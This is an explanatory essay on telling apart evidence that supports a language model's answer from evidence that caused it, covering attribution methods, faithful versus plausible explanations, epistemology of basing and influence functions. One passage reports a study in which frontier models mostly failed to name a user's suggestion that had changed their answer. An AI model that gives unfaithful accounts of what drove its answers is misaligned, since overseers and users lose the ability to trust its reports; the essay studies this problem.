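# Evidence that supports a claim and evidence that caused it in AI alignment research

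## What it means for evidence to support a claim or to cause it

Evidence supports an AI system's answer if its content, assuming it is true, makes the answer true or more likely to be true. Evidence causes the answer if, had it been missing or different, the system would have answered differently or been less likely to answer as it did. People who build and oversee AI systems want to know what supports an answer so they can decide whether to believe it, and what caused it so they know what they would have to change to get a different one. The same evidence often does both, which makes it easy to measure one and report it as the other.

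A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. For example, someone might ask one for the diameter of the moon, and it might answer "3,475 kilometers". This is correct, and Live Science's *The moon* gives the same figure. Any document has one of four relations to that answer.

| Document | Supports the answer? | Caused the answer? |
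|---|---|---|
| A page in the training text that gives the moon's diameter, and without which the model would have answered something else | Yes | Yes |
| An encyclopedia entry on the moon, written after training ended | Yes | No |
| A page in the training text about a road "3,475 kilometers" long, which made the model likelier to produce that string | No | Yes |
| A soup recipe | No | No |

The encyclopedia entry strongly supports the answer, but the model can't have learned the answer from it because the entry didn't exist during training. The entry could still cause the answer if software inserted it alongside the question. The road page produced the answer but gives no reason to believe it, so tracing the answer back to that page would teach someone about the model but not about the moon.

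Support in this sense does not require truth. A page that gives the moon's diameter as 5,000 kilometers supports the answer "5,000 kilometers", so a person checking facts still has to decide which pages to trust. The case in the first row is also rarer than it seems, because so many pages give the moon's diameter that removing any one of them would hardly affect a model.

### Where a cause can lie

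A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes generation formally. The program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

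The parameters get their values in training. The model receives a passage and predicts each next token, and the training program computes a loss, a single number that measures how bad the predictions were. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The program then computes the gradient, which lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise as that parameter increased. It moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next passage. A page about the moon leaves behind only small adjustments like these, mixed in with the adjustments from every other page. Researchers call the result parametric memory.

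The parameters normally stay fixed after training. The prompt is the text the model receives in use, which consists of the question and any instructions or documents supplied with it. As the model processes a prompt, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which differ between prompts.

A cause of "3,475 kilometers" can therefore lie in the training data, in the prompt, or in the internal computation that leads from the prompt to the answer. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that three separate research communities study these places and developed similar techniques with little contact. The same answer has causes in all three places. The moon page shaped the parameters, the parameters and the question together produced the activations, and the activations produced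 the answer.

Each place has its own counterfactual test, which changes or removes a suspected cause and checks whether the output changes. For the training data, the test is to train the model again without the page. For the prompt, it is to delete a sentence and run the model again. For the internal computation, it is to switch off or alter one component while the model runs. These tests require very different amounts of computation. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the prompt held 98 sentences, and 32 reruns with random sentences deleted were enough to estimate how much each sentence mattered. *LoRIF* (2026) checks the effect of removing just 50 training examples, one at a time, from a small set of 1,024 passages. That took 2,550 training runs of GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, because the run on the full data and the 50 runs with an example missing were each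 repeated with 50 random seeds. The repetition was needed because chance in training makes models differ even when they are trained on identical data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) treats this randomness as a reason for caution even about tests that do retrain. Nobody retrains a large model for this purpose, so a published figure for how much one page mattered is an estimate of what retraining would show.

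Small controlled versions of that experiment exist, and one produced something very like the road page. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,320 short, odd texts with the help of a model and trained language models on them, one text per experiment. Each text took one of the eight places in a training batch for 20 to 40 batches in a row, among ordinary material. One text begins with nonsense about hurricanes and ends by associating the feeling of joy with the color vermilion. Although nothing in the text is about water, a model trained on it continued the words "The color of polluted water is" with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

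Sun and colleagues measured the effect by dividing the probability of "vermilion" after training by its probability before, averaged over many prompts about the colors of unrelated things. They could also predict the effect from the probability the model gave the key word, at its place in the new text, before training. If that probability was below about one in a thousand, the word tended to leak into other contexts after training, and above that threshold it mostly did not. How strongly a text affected the model therefore depended on the probability the model already gave the key word, which no one could find by reading the text.

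The same mismatch can arise in the prompt. Suppose the prompt includes an article that gives the moon's radius as about 1,737 kilometers, and the model reports this figure as the diameter. A search for supporting sentences finds nothing, because nothing in the article supports the answer. A search for causes finds the sentence about the radius, which someone correcting the mistake needs to see. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a similar misreading to explain why they look for causes.

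### Corroborative and contributive attribution

The standard names for the two relations come from *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023). Worledge and colleagues objected that two fields used the word "attribution" for different things. Researchers in natural language processing used it for finding a source that supports an output, which the paper calls corroborative attribution. Researchers in machine learning used it for finding the training examples that shaped the output, which the paper calls contributive attribution. Worledge and colleagues defined both using the same components.

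The *attributable unit* is the piece of output that needs a source. It is written $z = (x, y, i, j)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output, and $i$ and $j$ mark where the piece begins and ends. In the moon example, $x$ is the question and the piece is the whole answer, "3,475 kilometers". A longer answer breaks into several units, since the two halves of "The moon is 3,475 kilometers across and has almost no air" may well need different sources.

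The *attribution domain* $D$ is the collection the sources come from, such as the training data, the web, or a set of trusted medical papers. Most approaches use outside collections. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of systems that generate text with evidence attached, counts 126 approaches that bring in external sources and 25 that rely on the model's own parameters.

The *evaluator* $v$ takes a unit $z$ and a source $s$ and returns a score $v(z, s)$. An attribution set consists of every pair $(z, s)$ whose score is at least a chosen cutoff $\alpha$.

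Nearly all the difference between support and cause sits in the choice of $v$.

A corroborative evaluator compares the content of a unit with that of a source and returns 1 if the source supports the unit and 0 if it doesn't. Worledge and colleagues describe three common ones. Exact match tests whether the words of the unit appear in the source. Valid paraphrase tests whether the unit, written out as a full sentence, restates something in the source without changing the conditions under which it is true. Textual entailment tests whether the unit follows from the source, so a page that gives only the radius can support a claim about the diameter by simple arithmetic. In ordinary language, "follows from" is always somewhat approximate, and in practice a person or a model trained for the purpose makes the judgment.

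In the moon example, exact match makes errors in both directions. It rejects the Live Science page, which supports the answer, because the page has "3,475 km" and the answer has "3,475 kilometers". It accepts the road page, which has the exact string but doesn't support the answer. Exact match is still used because it takes little compute. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that takes about four and a half seconds to search all 3.2 billion documents (about 4.6 trillion tokens) used to train an openly published language model for passages that match an answer word for word. They warn users not to read the matches as causes of the output or as evidence for it. The road page shows why the warning about evidence is needed. The paper is less settled about causes than the warning suggests, since it also describes the method as resting on a heuristic that overlapping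 documents are *likely* to have been influential. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) lists word overlap, loss gradients and internal states as rival bases for methods that are all called training data attribution, so the name doesn't show which relation a method measures.

A contributive evaluator needs a second model. The sources now have to come from the training data, and the score depends on comparing the model trained on everything in $D$ with a counterfactual model trained on everything except $s$. Worledge and colleagues define two versions of the comparison. The loss-based version asks how much the loss on the original answer would differ between the two models. The output-based version lets the second model answer the question itself and asks whether its answer $y'$ still backs up the original one:

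$$v_{\text{output}}(z, s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v_{\text{corr}}(z, y') = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model, retrained without the page on the moon, answers "At least 3,000 kilometers". The figure of 3,475 kilometers does not follow from that, so the answer has changed and the page counts as a contributor. If the retrained model answers "3,475,000 meters" instead, the length is the same and the page does not count. This assumes that $v_{\text{corr}}$ is entailment; under exact match, the switch from kilometers to meters would count as a change.

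The loss-based version doesn't take any of this into account. If the retrained model tends to answer in meters, it gives the string "3,475 kilometers" a low probability, so its loss on that string is high and the page is counted as influential because the units changed. Or suppose that removing the page lowers the probability of the original answer from 90% to 60%. The loss rises clearly, from about 0.11 to 0.51, but the model's most likely answer stays the same. Which version is better depends on the purpose. The loss captures small effects that never show up in an answer, some of which add up over many pages. The output is what matters for explaining why the model gave this answer rather than another.

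Worledge and colleagues favored the output-based version for that reason, but in 2023 they knew of nobody who had built one for large language models. Existing methods all estimated effects on the loss. Influence functions, the best known of these methods, do this from gradients without retraining. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) includes a test that comes close to the output-based version. It starts with training data that contains deliberate errors (Canada in place of Italy, for instance) and has each method rank the examples most responsible for the model's wrong answers. It then removes the top ten per entity, retrains the model, and counts by exact match how often the wrong answer still appears. The data attribution methods reduced the wrong answers more than simpler baselines did. But because the test removes ten examples at a time, it doesn't show which of them caused the wrong answers.

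### What depends on the model

A corroborative set depends on the answer, whoever gives it, so the same pages support an answer equally whether it comes from one model, another model or a person. A contributive set is specific to one model. If two companies' models both answer "3,475 kilometers", a page that only one company collected can have been a cause of the answer only for that company's model.

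The original definition of contributive attribution covers only training data. An appendix by Worledge and colleagues suggests extending it to the prompt by asking what the model would have answered without the source. Attribution to the prompt still depends on the model. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) gave three open models further training on cybersecurity documents. Before and after that training, they used four attribution methods to rank the passages in a prompt by how much each contributed. The questions and passages stayed the same, and only the model's knowledge changed. Agreement between the two rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical. The scores also tended to fall under three of the four methods.

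Trinh and colleagues treat it as a failure that a passage supporting the answer can score near zero because the model could already answer correctly without it. A system that relies on the score may then discard a passage that a reader needs for checking the answer. That danger is real, but the methods are not obviously at fault. A removal test should give a low score when removing the passage would leave the answer unchanged, though whether such a test captures everything people mean by "cause" is a harder question. The mistake comes later, when someone takes a low contributive score to mean that the passage is irrelevant to the claim.

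Some tasks need evidence that supports a claim, and others need evidence that caused it. A fact-checker needs support from a trustworthy source, and one such source may be enough. An author who wants payment for work that shaped a model's output has to show causation, as does a regulator checking that a deleted record no longer affects a model. Worledge and colleagues argue that some tasks need both support and causation. Showing that a model has memorized a passage requires showing that the output matches the passage exactly and that the passage was highly influential in producing it. Debugging also needs both, because methods for finding causes sometimes flag training examples whose content has no visible connection to the bad output, and removing those examples may not change the output's meaning.

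### Faithful and plausible explanations

Research on explaining AI decisions has an older pair of terms for nearly the same distinction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. They did not invent the terms, but they argued that researchers kept confusing the two and that this could do harm. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction. An explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to look further.

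Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. People's ratings measure plausibility instead. Comparing an explanation with one written by a human expert has the same problem, since the expert describes how the model *should* have decided.

Better decisions by users are weak evidence that an explanation shows what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the explanations that looked good, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had used.

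Faithfulness corresponds to cause, and plausibility corresponds more loosely to support. An explanation of the moon answer that cites an encyclopedia is plausible because the encyclopedia supports the figure, but it is faithful only if the encyclopedia influenced the answer.

The loosest match is between plausibility and support. Support is a relation between the content of the evidence and the content of the claim, and it holds whether or not anyone notices it, while plausibility is an effect on an audience. Readers can find a correct proof unconvincing or a bad argument convincing. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites findings that a model's explanation of its own answer often persuades people even when the answer is wrong. It also notes that a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer. The explanation "I gave that number because it turns up so often in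 texts about roads" might describe exactly how the model reached its answer but give no reason to believe the number.

Cause is a relation between a source and an output, whereas faithfulness is a property of a report, so the road page was a cause even if nobody ever writes about it. Readers may also infer more from a report than it contains. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that explaining behavior involves two steps, attributing causes and attributing social behavior, so an explanation that gets the causes right can still mislead people about what kind of behavior they are looking at.

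Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful one will probably never be found. They want researchers to ask instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. No one can observe a model's reasoning process directly, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes current evaluation as a collection of proxy tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

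The most common stand-in is the counterfactual test. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) apply it in *Did the Model Use That?* to answers that agree with a user's suggestion. Suppose the user writes, "I think the moon is 3,475 kilometers across", and the model agrees. Its agreement is independent confirmation if it would have given that figure anyway, but adds no evidence if it gave the figure only because the user did. The cause of the answer therefore determines how much the answer can support anything else, though the user sees the same answer in both cases.

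Zhou and colleagues tested whether a suggestion had influenced a model's answer by asking the question again four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it and at most one of the four new answers matched it. If three or four matched, they counted it as not influential, and if two matched, they left the case unscored. They then tested whether models could report this difference when instructed to name whatever their answer had depended on. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where random guessing scores 0.50. Most rarely named the suggestion even when it had changed the answer. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of the cases where it had been influential and in 65% of the cases where it had not.

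Zhou and colleagues write that the test measures dependence, not internal reliance. A suggestion that reinforced an answer the model would have given anyway counts as having had no influence, regardless of how it affected the model's activations.

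## When a supporting reason is also the reason for a belief

Philosophers ask the same question about people. In *Believing For a Reason*, Turri imagines a juror who has paid close attention to a trial and has excellent evidence that the defendant is guilty. She ignores the evidence, tosses a coin, and believes he is guilty because it lands heads. Her belief is true and she has good reasons for it, but those reasons are not why she believes it.

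Epistemologists distinguish two kinds of justification, which Bondy and Carter explain in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*. A claim has *propositional* justification for anyone who has good reasons to believe it. A person's belief has *doxastic* justification only if she holds it on the basis of those reasons. The trial evidence gives the juror propositional justification for "he is guilty", but her belief lacks doxastic justification because she based it on a coin toss. Her belief does not stand in the basing relation to the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines this as the relation between a belief and a reason for which the person holds it.

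People can base beliefs on bad reasons, and beliefs can also have causes that are not reasons. *Epistemic Reasons II* gives an example of each. Bobby expects to meet an old friend again because he read it in a fortune cookie, which is a poor reason but still his reason. Jessie has a brain lesion that caused some groundless beliefs, and she has no reason for holding them.

### Causes that are also reasons

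Most philosophers who write about basing favor some version of the causal theory, on which a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes the belief in the right way. Turri defends the causal part of this theory by arguing that reasons make a difference to belief. If you thought an eyewitness's testimony was a juror's reason for believing the defendant guilty, and then learned that it had no effect on whether or how strongly she believed this, you would conclude that it was not her reason. Turri also argues that something has to explain why one reason counts and another doesn't. In his example, a master butcher who can judge the weight of a slab of meat by eye sees both the slab and the reading on the scale. If the butcher believes "25 pounds" for only one of these reasons, some fact must make it his reason, and that fact can be that the reason caused his belief.

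A cause in this sense may sustain a belief that it didn't start. Philosophers disagree about the opposite case, in which the original cause is gone. Most people, for example, can't remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia. Some philosophers say the belief is still based on the forgotten source, while others say a person can't base a belief on a reason she no longer has.

The words "in the right way" are there because of an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. A man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg, so he believes that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause that belief, but it is not his reason for it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

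The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to rule out such chains. One, from Kevin McCain, counts only direct causes. This gives the right result for Sylvia, because the pain directly causes the belief about the leg and the sight of her does not. But the rule also excludes ordinary multi-step reasoning. If Sally infers *q* from *p*, and then *t* from *q*, McCain has to say that her belief in *t* is not based on *p*, although he allows that it depends on *p*. Directness also doesn't seem to be enough. In one of Turri's cases, a malfunction in Wilt's brain makes his belief that the lettuce has wilted directly cause a belief that the Patriots will win twelve games.

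Ru Ye adds a different condition, that the reason must cause the belief *because* the person believes that the reason supports it. The man with the scalded leg doesn't think that seeing Sylvia is evidence of pain, so his case doesn't meet this condition. Turri's own solution is that the reason must cause the belief in a way that manifests one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of taking experience at face value or drawing a certain kind of inference.

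A case from Ram Neta, which Bondy and Carter discuss, suggests that a reason can both support a belief and cause it without being the person's reason for the belief. Roderick thinks the only worthwhile thing he ever did was to solve a famous problem about the definition of knowledge. On his deathbed he learns that his solution fails. He thinks this failure supports the conclusion that his life was worthless, and he comes to believe that conclusion, but he does so out of despair and never draws the inference. The failure caused a belief that he thinks it supports, but the support played no part in causing the belief. A page about the moon could affect a language model in a similar way if it made "3,475 kilometers" more likely only by repeating the string, as a page about a road of that length would.

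### The lawyer and the tarot cards

The causal theory also faces the opposite objection, that a belief can rest on a reason that did not cause it. Keith Lehrer raised it in 1971 with this example. The evidence shows that a lawyer's client committed seven of eight murders, and everyone assumes he committed the eighth too. The lawyer has complete faith in tarot cards, and he believes his client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a long, sound argument that he recognizes as proof that his client is innocent of it. But the murders were so horrible that he badly wants to believe the killer of all eight victims has been found. The argument alone could not overcome that desire, so he keeps believing in his client's innocence only because of his faith in the cards.

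Lehrer held that the lawyer knows, because of the proof, that his client is innocent. If Lehrer is right, the lawyer's belief is based on a proof that neither produced nor sustains it.

Many philosophers don't share the intuition that the lawyer knows. Alvin Goldman wrote that if he clearly imagines the cards alone fixing the belief, it seems wrong to say that the lawyer knows. Turri agrees, but admits that he has not found a way to argue for this without assuming what he wants to prove. Robert Audi did offer arguments, which Korcz (1997) reviews in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*. Audi argued that the lawyer is right only by luck. The lawyer would have believed his client guilty if the cards had indicated guilt, and given what they did indicate, he would have believed in his client's innocence even if it had been false.

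Korcz replies that Audi's points depend on the cards being unreliable. If the cards are always right and the lawyer knows it, the proof could add to the justification he already has. This answers Audi but weakens the example, because reliable cards justify the belief without the proof. That the lawyer is justified then no longer shows that his belief rests on the proof.

Marshall Swain tried to accept Lehrer's verdict while keeping something close to a causal theory. On his account, roughly, a belief rests on a reason if the reason caused it, or would have caused it in a situation where the actual causes were missing but the person still had both the reason and the belief. For the lawyer, that is a situation without the cards in which he still has the proof and still believes his client is innocent. His desire to believe in the client's guilt can't be operating there, because it would have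 stopped him from believing in the client's innocence. Nothing else prevents the proof from causing the belief, so the proof would have caused it, and the belief rests on the proof.

A plain removal test gives the opposite answer, because the lawyer would stop believing if the cards were taken away. Swain gets his result by holding the belief fixed while he changes its causes, which leads to trouble in other cases. Joseph Tolliver describes a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period, the time it takes to swing. Her belief about the period rests on her belief about the length. But if she had held both beliefs without measuring anything, she could have worked out the length from the period, so Swain's account seems to make her belief about the length rest on her belief about the period as well. Turri objects that a reserve cause makes no difference. He imagines a deciding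 baseball game that Curt Schilling wins for the Red Sox. Pedro Martinez would have pitched and won in his place, but he sits in the clubhouse and does nothing to win the game.

Doxastic accounts don't require a reason to cause the belief. On the simplest version, a belief rests on a reason if the person believes that the reason is a good one for it. The lawyer believes this about the proof. Martin, another of Turri's characters, judges that two facts are each good evidence of life elsewhere in the universe. But he is so worn out by looking for an academic job that one of these judgments has no effect on him, and he believes there is such life because of the other fact alone. If Martin's case is possible, judging a reason to be good isn't enough to make a belief rest on it.

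Bondy and Carter defend a more demanding doxastic view, on which the person must take her belief in the evidence to be a good reason for her belief in the conclusion. They replace Lehrer's tarot case with a simpler one, in which brain scientists have made all evidence about a client's guilt causally inert for his lawyer. She still examines the evidence skillfully and recognizes that it supports her belief in his innocence. Bondy and Carter say that she has drawn an inference, and that this is enough for her belief to be based on the evidence. They think Lehrer's lawyer is plausibly justified too, but they don't insist that he *knows*, since he could easily have drawn a different card.

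In *Epistemic basing relation*, Bondy (2017) also describes a dispositional account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief if they lose the reason. Lehrer's lawyer would keep his belief without the proof but lose it without the cards, so on this account it rests on the cards. In *Dispositions and the problem of the basing relation*, Vahid argues against using dispositions to exclude deviant chains.

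Intuitions about the lawyer have not settled the matter in fifty years. Both sides agree that the proof supports his belief and that the cards sustain it. To change his mind, someone would have to undermine his trust in the cards. Yet in court he would cite the proof, and he could be sincere, as people often are when they explain themselves by reasons that had no effect on them.

### When removing a cause changes nothing

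The dispositional account has a problem with people who have more than one sufficient reason for a belief. In Neta's *Basing Is Conjuring*, So-Hyun sees a dog and recalls that hairless dogs of that appearance are typically Chinese Cresteds, just as her friend points at it and calls it a Chinese Crested. Suppose either reason would have been enough. If So-Hyun lost one, she would still believe because of the other, so a simple removal test implies that her belief rests on neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such cases to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, where either the four corner legs or the middle one would hold it up. Turri, who argues that reasons are difference-makers, says he has no clear intuitions about these cases and leaves them open.

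Any test that works by removal has this problem, and it can be severe. Suppose a model's training data may include either or both of two identical pages, A and B, and the model answers a question correctly if it trained on at least one of them.

| Pages in the training data | Correct answer? |
|---|---|
| A and B | Yes |
| A only | Yes |
| B only | Yes |
| Neither | No |

When both pages are present, removing either one alone doesn't change the answer, so each page gets a score of zero. Removing both does change it. The two scores add up to zero, even though the pages together determine whether the answer is right.

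A common remedy is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Add the pages one at a time, credit each page with the change that occurs when it arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. Write $v$ for the result, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If A comes first, it changes the result from 0 to 1. If it comes second, it changes nothing. Its value is

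$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{A\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

B also gets one half, and the shares now add up to the whole effect. With a thousand identical pages, each would get one thousandth. This seems a reasonable way to divide a payment, but it's an odd way to judge whether A caused the output. If someone posts a third copy, A's share falls from a half to a third, even though A's content and the model's answer haven't changed.

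The Shapley value also doesn't distinguish a cause from a backup. Korcz retells an example from Jonathan Kvanvig in which a timer turns on a lamp at seven o'clock. If the timer had failed, a person would have flipped the switch. The lamp lights if the timer works, the person is ready to act, or both, so the outcomes are the same as in the table of pages. The timer and the person each get a Shapley value of one half, even though the person never touched the switch. Someone who knows only which combinations leave the lamp on can't tell which of the two lit it without looking at what happened between the cause and the effect.

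A removal test is therefore much more informative when the output changes than when it doesn't. An unchanged output may mean that the source was irrelevant, that a duplicate was also producing the output, or that a backup took over once the source was removed. A backup is a plausible explanation for the passages that scored near zero in the experiment by Trinh and colleagues, because the model could already answer without them.

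Removing groups of sources helps only if someone knows which ones to group. The 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches form about five quintillion pairs, too many to try, and a fact may appear on thousands of pages. A condition in McCain's theory of basing is a useful complement. It tests, in effect, whether the belief survives when all the *other* direct causes are removed. Page A passes because the model still answers correctly with A alone, and a soup recipe fails, but the person standing next to the lamp also passes.

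### From support to cause

When people find a source that supports what a model has said, they are often tempted to reason like this:

1. Source *s* supports the output.
2. The model had access to *s*, in its training data or its prompt.
3. So *s* is why the model gave the output.

Someone can have evidence that supports a belief and still hold the belief for another reason. Turri's juror had access to evidence that supported her verdict, but she based the verdict on a coin flip. Bondy and Carter describe Sam, who has seen a reliable forecast giving a 95% chance of rain but doesn't trust forecasts. She believes it will rain because she woke up feeling sure, and the forecast played no part in her belief.

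An argument can fall short of proof and still be good evidence. How good this one is depends on how often a source would support the output if the model had *not* used it. Let $U$ mean that the model used *s*, in the sense that *s* was a cause of the output, and let $S$ mean that *s* supports the output. Premise 2 matters because without access the probability of $U$ is zero. Given access, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model used the source once someone has found that it supports the output:

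$$P(U \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(S \mid U)\,P(U) + P(S \mid \neg U)\,P(\neg U)}$$

Suppose that before anyone checks for support, the chance that the model used *s* is 0.5, and that a source the model used has a 0.95 chance of supporting the output. If unused sources support the output 10% of the time, finding that *s* supports it raises the probability that the model used *s* to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.05), or about 0.90. If unused sources support the output half the time, the probability rises only to about 0.66. If they support it 95% of the time, the probability stays at 0.5, so the support is no evidence that the model used *s*.

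The result also depends on the starting probability, which may be far below 0.5 for one page among many. If it is 0.01, the result is only about 0.09, even with the favorable 10% figure.

Support is good evidence of cause when the content is unusual. Nearly every page that gives the moon's diameter supports the answer "3,475 kilometers", whether or not the model learned anything from it. But suppose the model answers "3,457 kilometers", with two digits swapped, and one page in its training data has the same error. Few pages the model didn't learn from would support that answer, so the match is much better evidence that the page was a cause, even though the page is wrong about the diameter.

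How a source was found also affects whether its support for an answer is evidence that the model used it. A program that searches for supporting passages will return them even if the model used none of them, and so will an advocate who picks what to show. Among sources found that way, nearly all the unused ones support the answer. The rate for unused sources in general could be estimated from comparable pages that the model can't have used, because they were written after its training ended and weren't in its prompt. If those pages support the model's answers as often as the training pages do, support alone is no evidence that a training page was a cause.

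### From cause to support

People also make the opposite inference, judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. Philosophers call this the genetic fallacy when the origin has no bearing on the truth. In an example from Farnam Street, a girl asks her parents whether her thighs are fat. They tell her that her thighs are nice, and she answers, "You're just saying that!" She may be right about their motive, but that doesn't make what they said false.

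In 1938 Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at an idea, from the context of justification, which is the grounds for accepting it. This distinction is now standard in the philosophy of science. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream isn't evidence about benzene, but it also gives no reason to doubt the evidence that chemists found.

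Still, people should sometimes ask where a belief came from. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with his belief that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy. He believes this because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. His memory helps explain why he holds the belief and is also his grounds for it. Silva (2016) points out that learning the cause of a belief can strengthen it, as when someone learns that the fact she believes in caused her belief. It can also refute the belief, if the cause turns out to be a fact incompatible with it.

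A debunking argument starts from a claim about where a person's beliefs or other mental states come from, or don't come from, and concludes that they are poorly justified (Korman 2019, *Debunking arguments*). Philosophers have made such arguments against beliefs about morality, religion, mathematics and much else. In a well-known moral version, natural selection explains why people have the moral beliefs they do, and would have given them the same beliefs whatever the moral truth was. Schechter argues in *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief* that information about origins undermines a belief by helping to rule out explanations of how it could have come to fit the facts. Some philosophers deny that origins ever bear directly on justification. They say that learning about an origin only brings other relevant facts to light, for instance that equally well-informed people disagree.

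One way to tell a good debunking argument from the genetic fallacy is to ask whether the basis for the belief was more likely to exist if the belief was true than if it was false. The girl's parents would have said that her thighs were nice either way, so their saying it is no evidence, though it may still be true. Likewise, if a page about a road is the only reason a model answers "3,475 kilometers", the model would have given that answer whatever the size of the moon. Anyone who believed the figure only because the model gave it should stop relying on it until they find another source, such as the encyclopedia entry, which supports the figure as well as it did before.

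## Influence functions and the causal question they answer

An influence function estimates, from the trained model alone, how retraining without one example would change the model. It calculates the effect of giving that example very slightly less weight, then extrapolates to removing it entirely. Frank Hampel developed the idea in the 1970s for robust statistics, which studies how much a few unusual data points can distort an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to modern machine learning.

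### From one example to one score

Suppose there are $n$ training examples, and write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$ when the model has parameters $\theta$. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the new parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimize $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$. Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ cancels the example's share of the average, which amounts to removing it. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

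$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

If $\epsilon$ is small, the new minimum lies close to the old one, and straight lines approximate both gradients well. Let $\Delta$ be the shift from $\hat\theta$ to $\hat\theta_\epsilon$. Let $H$ be the Hessian of $R$, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how fast each slope changes as each parameter moves. Since $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero at the old minimum, this leaves

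$$0 \approx \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) + \left[H + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\right]\Delta$$

The last term multiplies one small quantity by another, so the standard derivation drops it:

$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient measures how strongly the example pulls on the parameters, and the inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters. The same pull moves the parameters a long way in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, but barely moves them where it rises steeply, because moving there would raise the loss on the other examples.

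Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a query, such as the question about the moon with its answer, gives the influence score:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{query}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{query}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A positive score means that giving $z$ more weight would raise the loss on the query. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, call such an example harmful to the prediction and one with a negative score helpful. Multiplying the score by $-1/n$ estimates how removing $z$ would change the loss. The score does not measure whether $z$ supports the answer.

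### A case to work by hand

A model with one parameter $\theta$ predicts the same number every time. Its training data are 2, 4 and 9, and its loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so the model predicts 5. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient on the example 9 is $5 - 9 = -4$, so the estimated shift in the prediction is $4\epsilon$. Removing 9 corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/3$, which gives an estimate of $-1.33$. The actual shift is $-2$, because the mean of 2 and 4 is 3.

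| Example removed | New prediction | True change | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | +1.5 | +1.00 |
| 4 | 5.5 | +0.5 | +0.33 |
| 9 | 3 | −2 | −1.33 |

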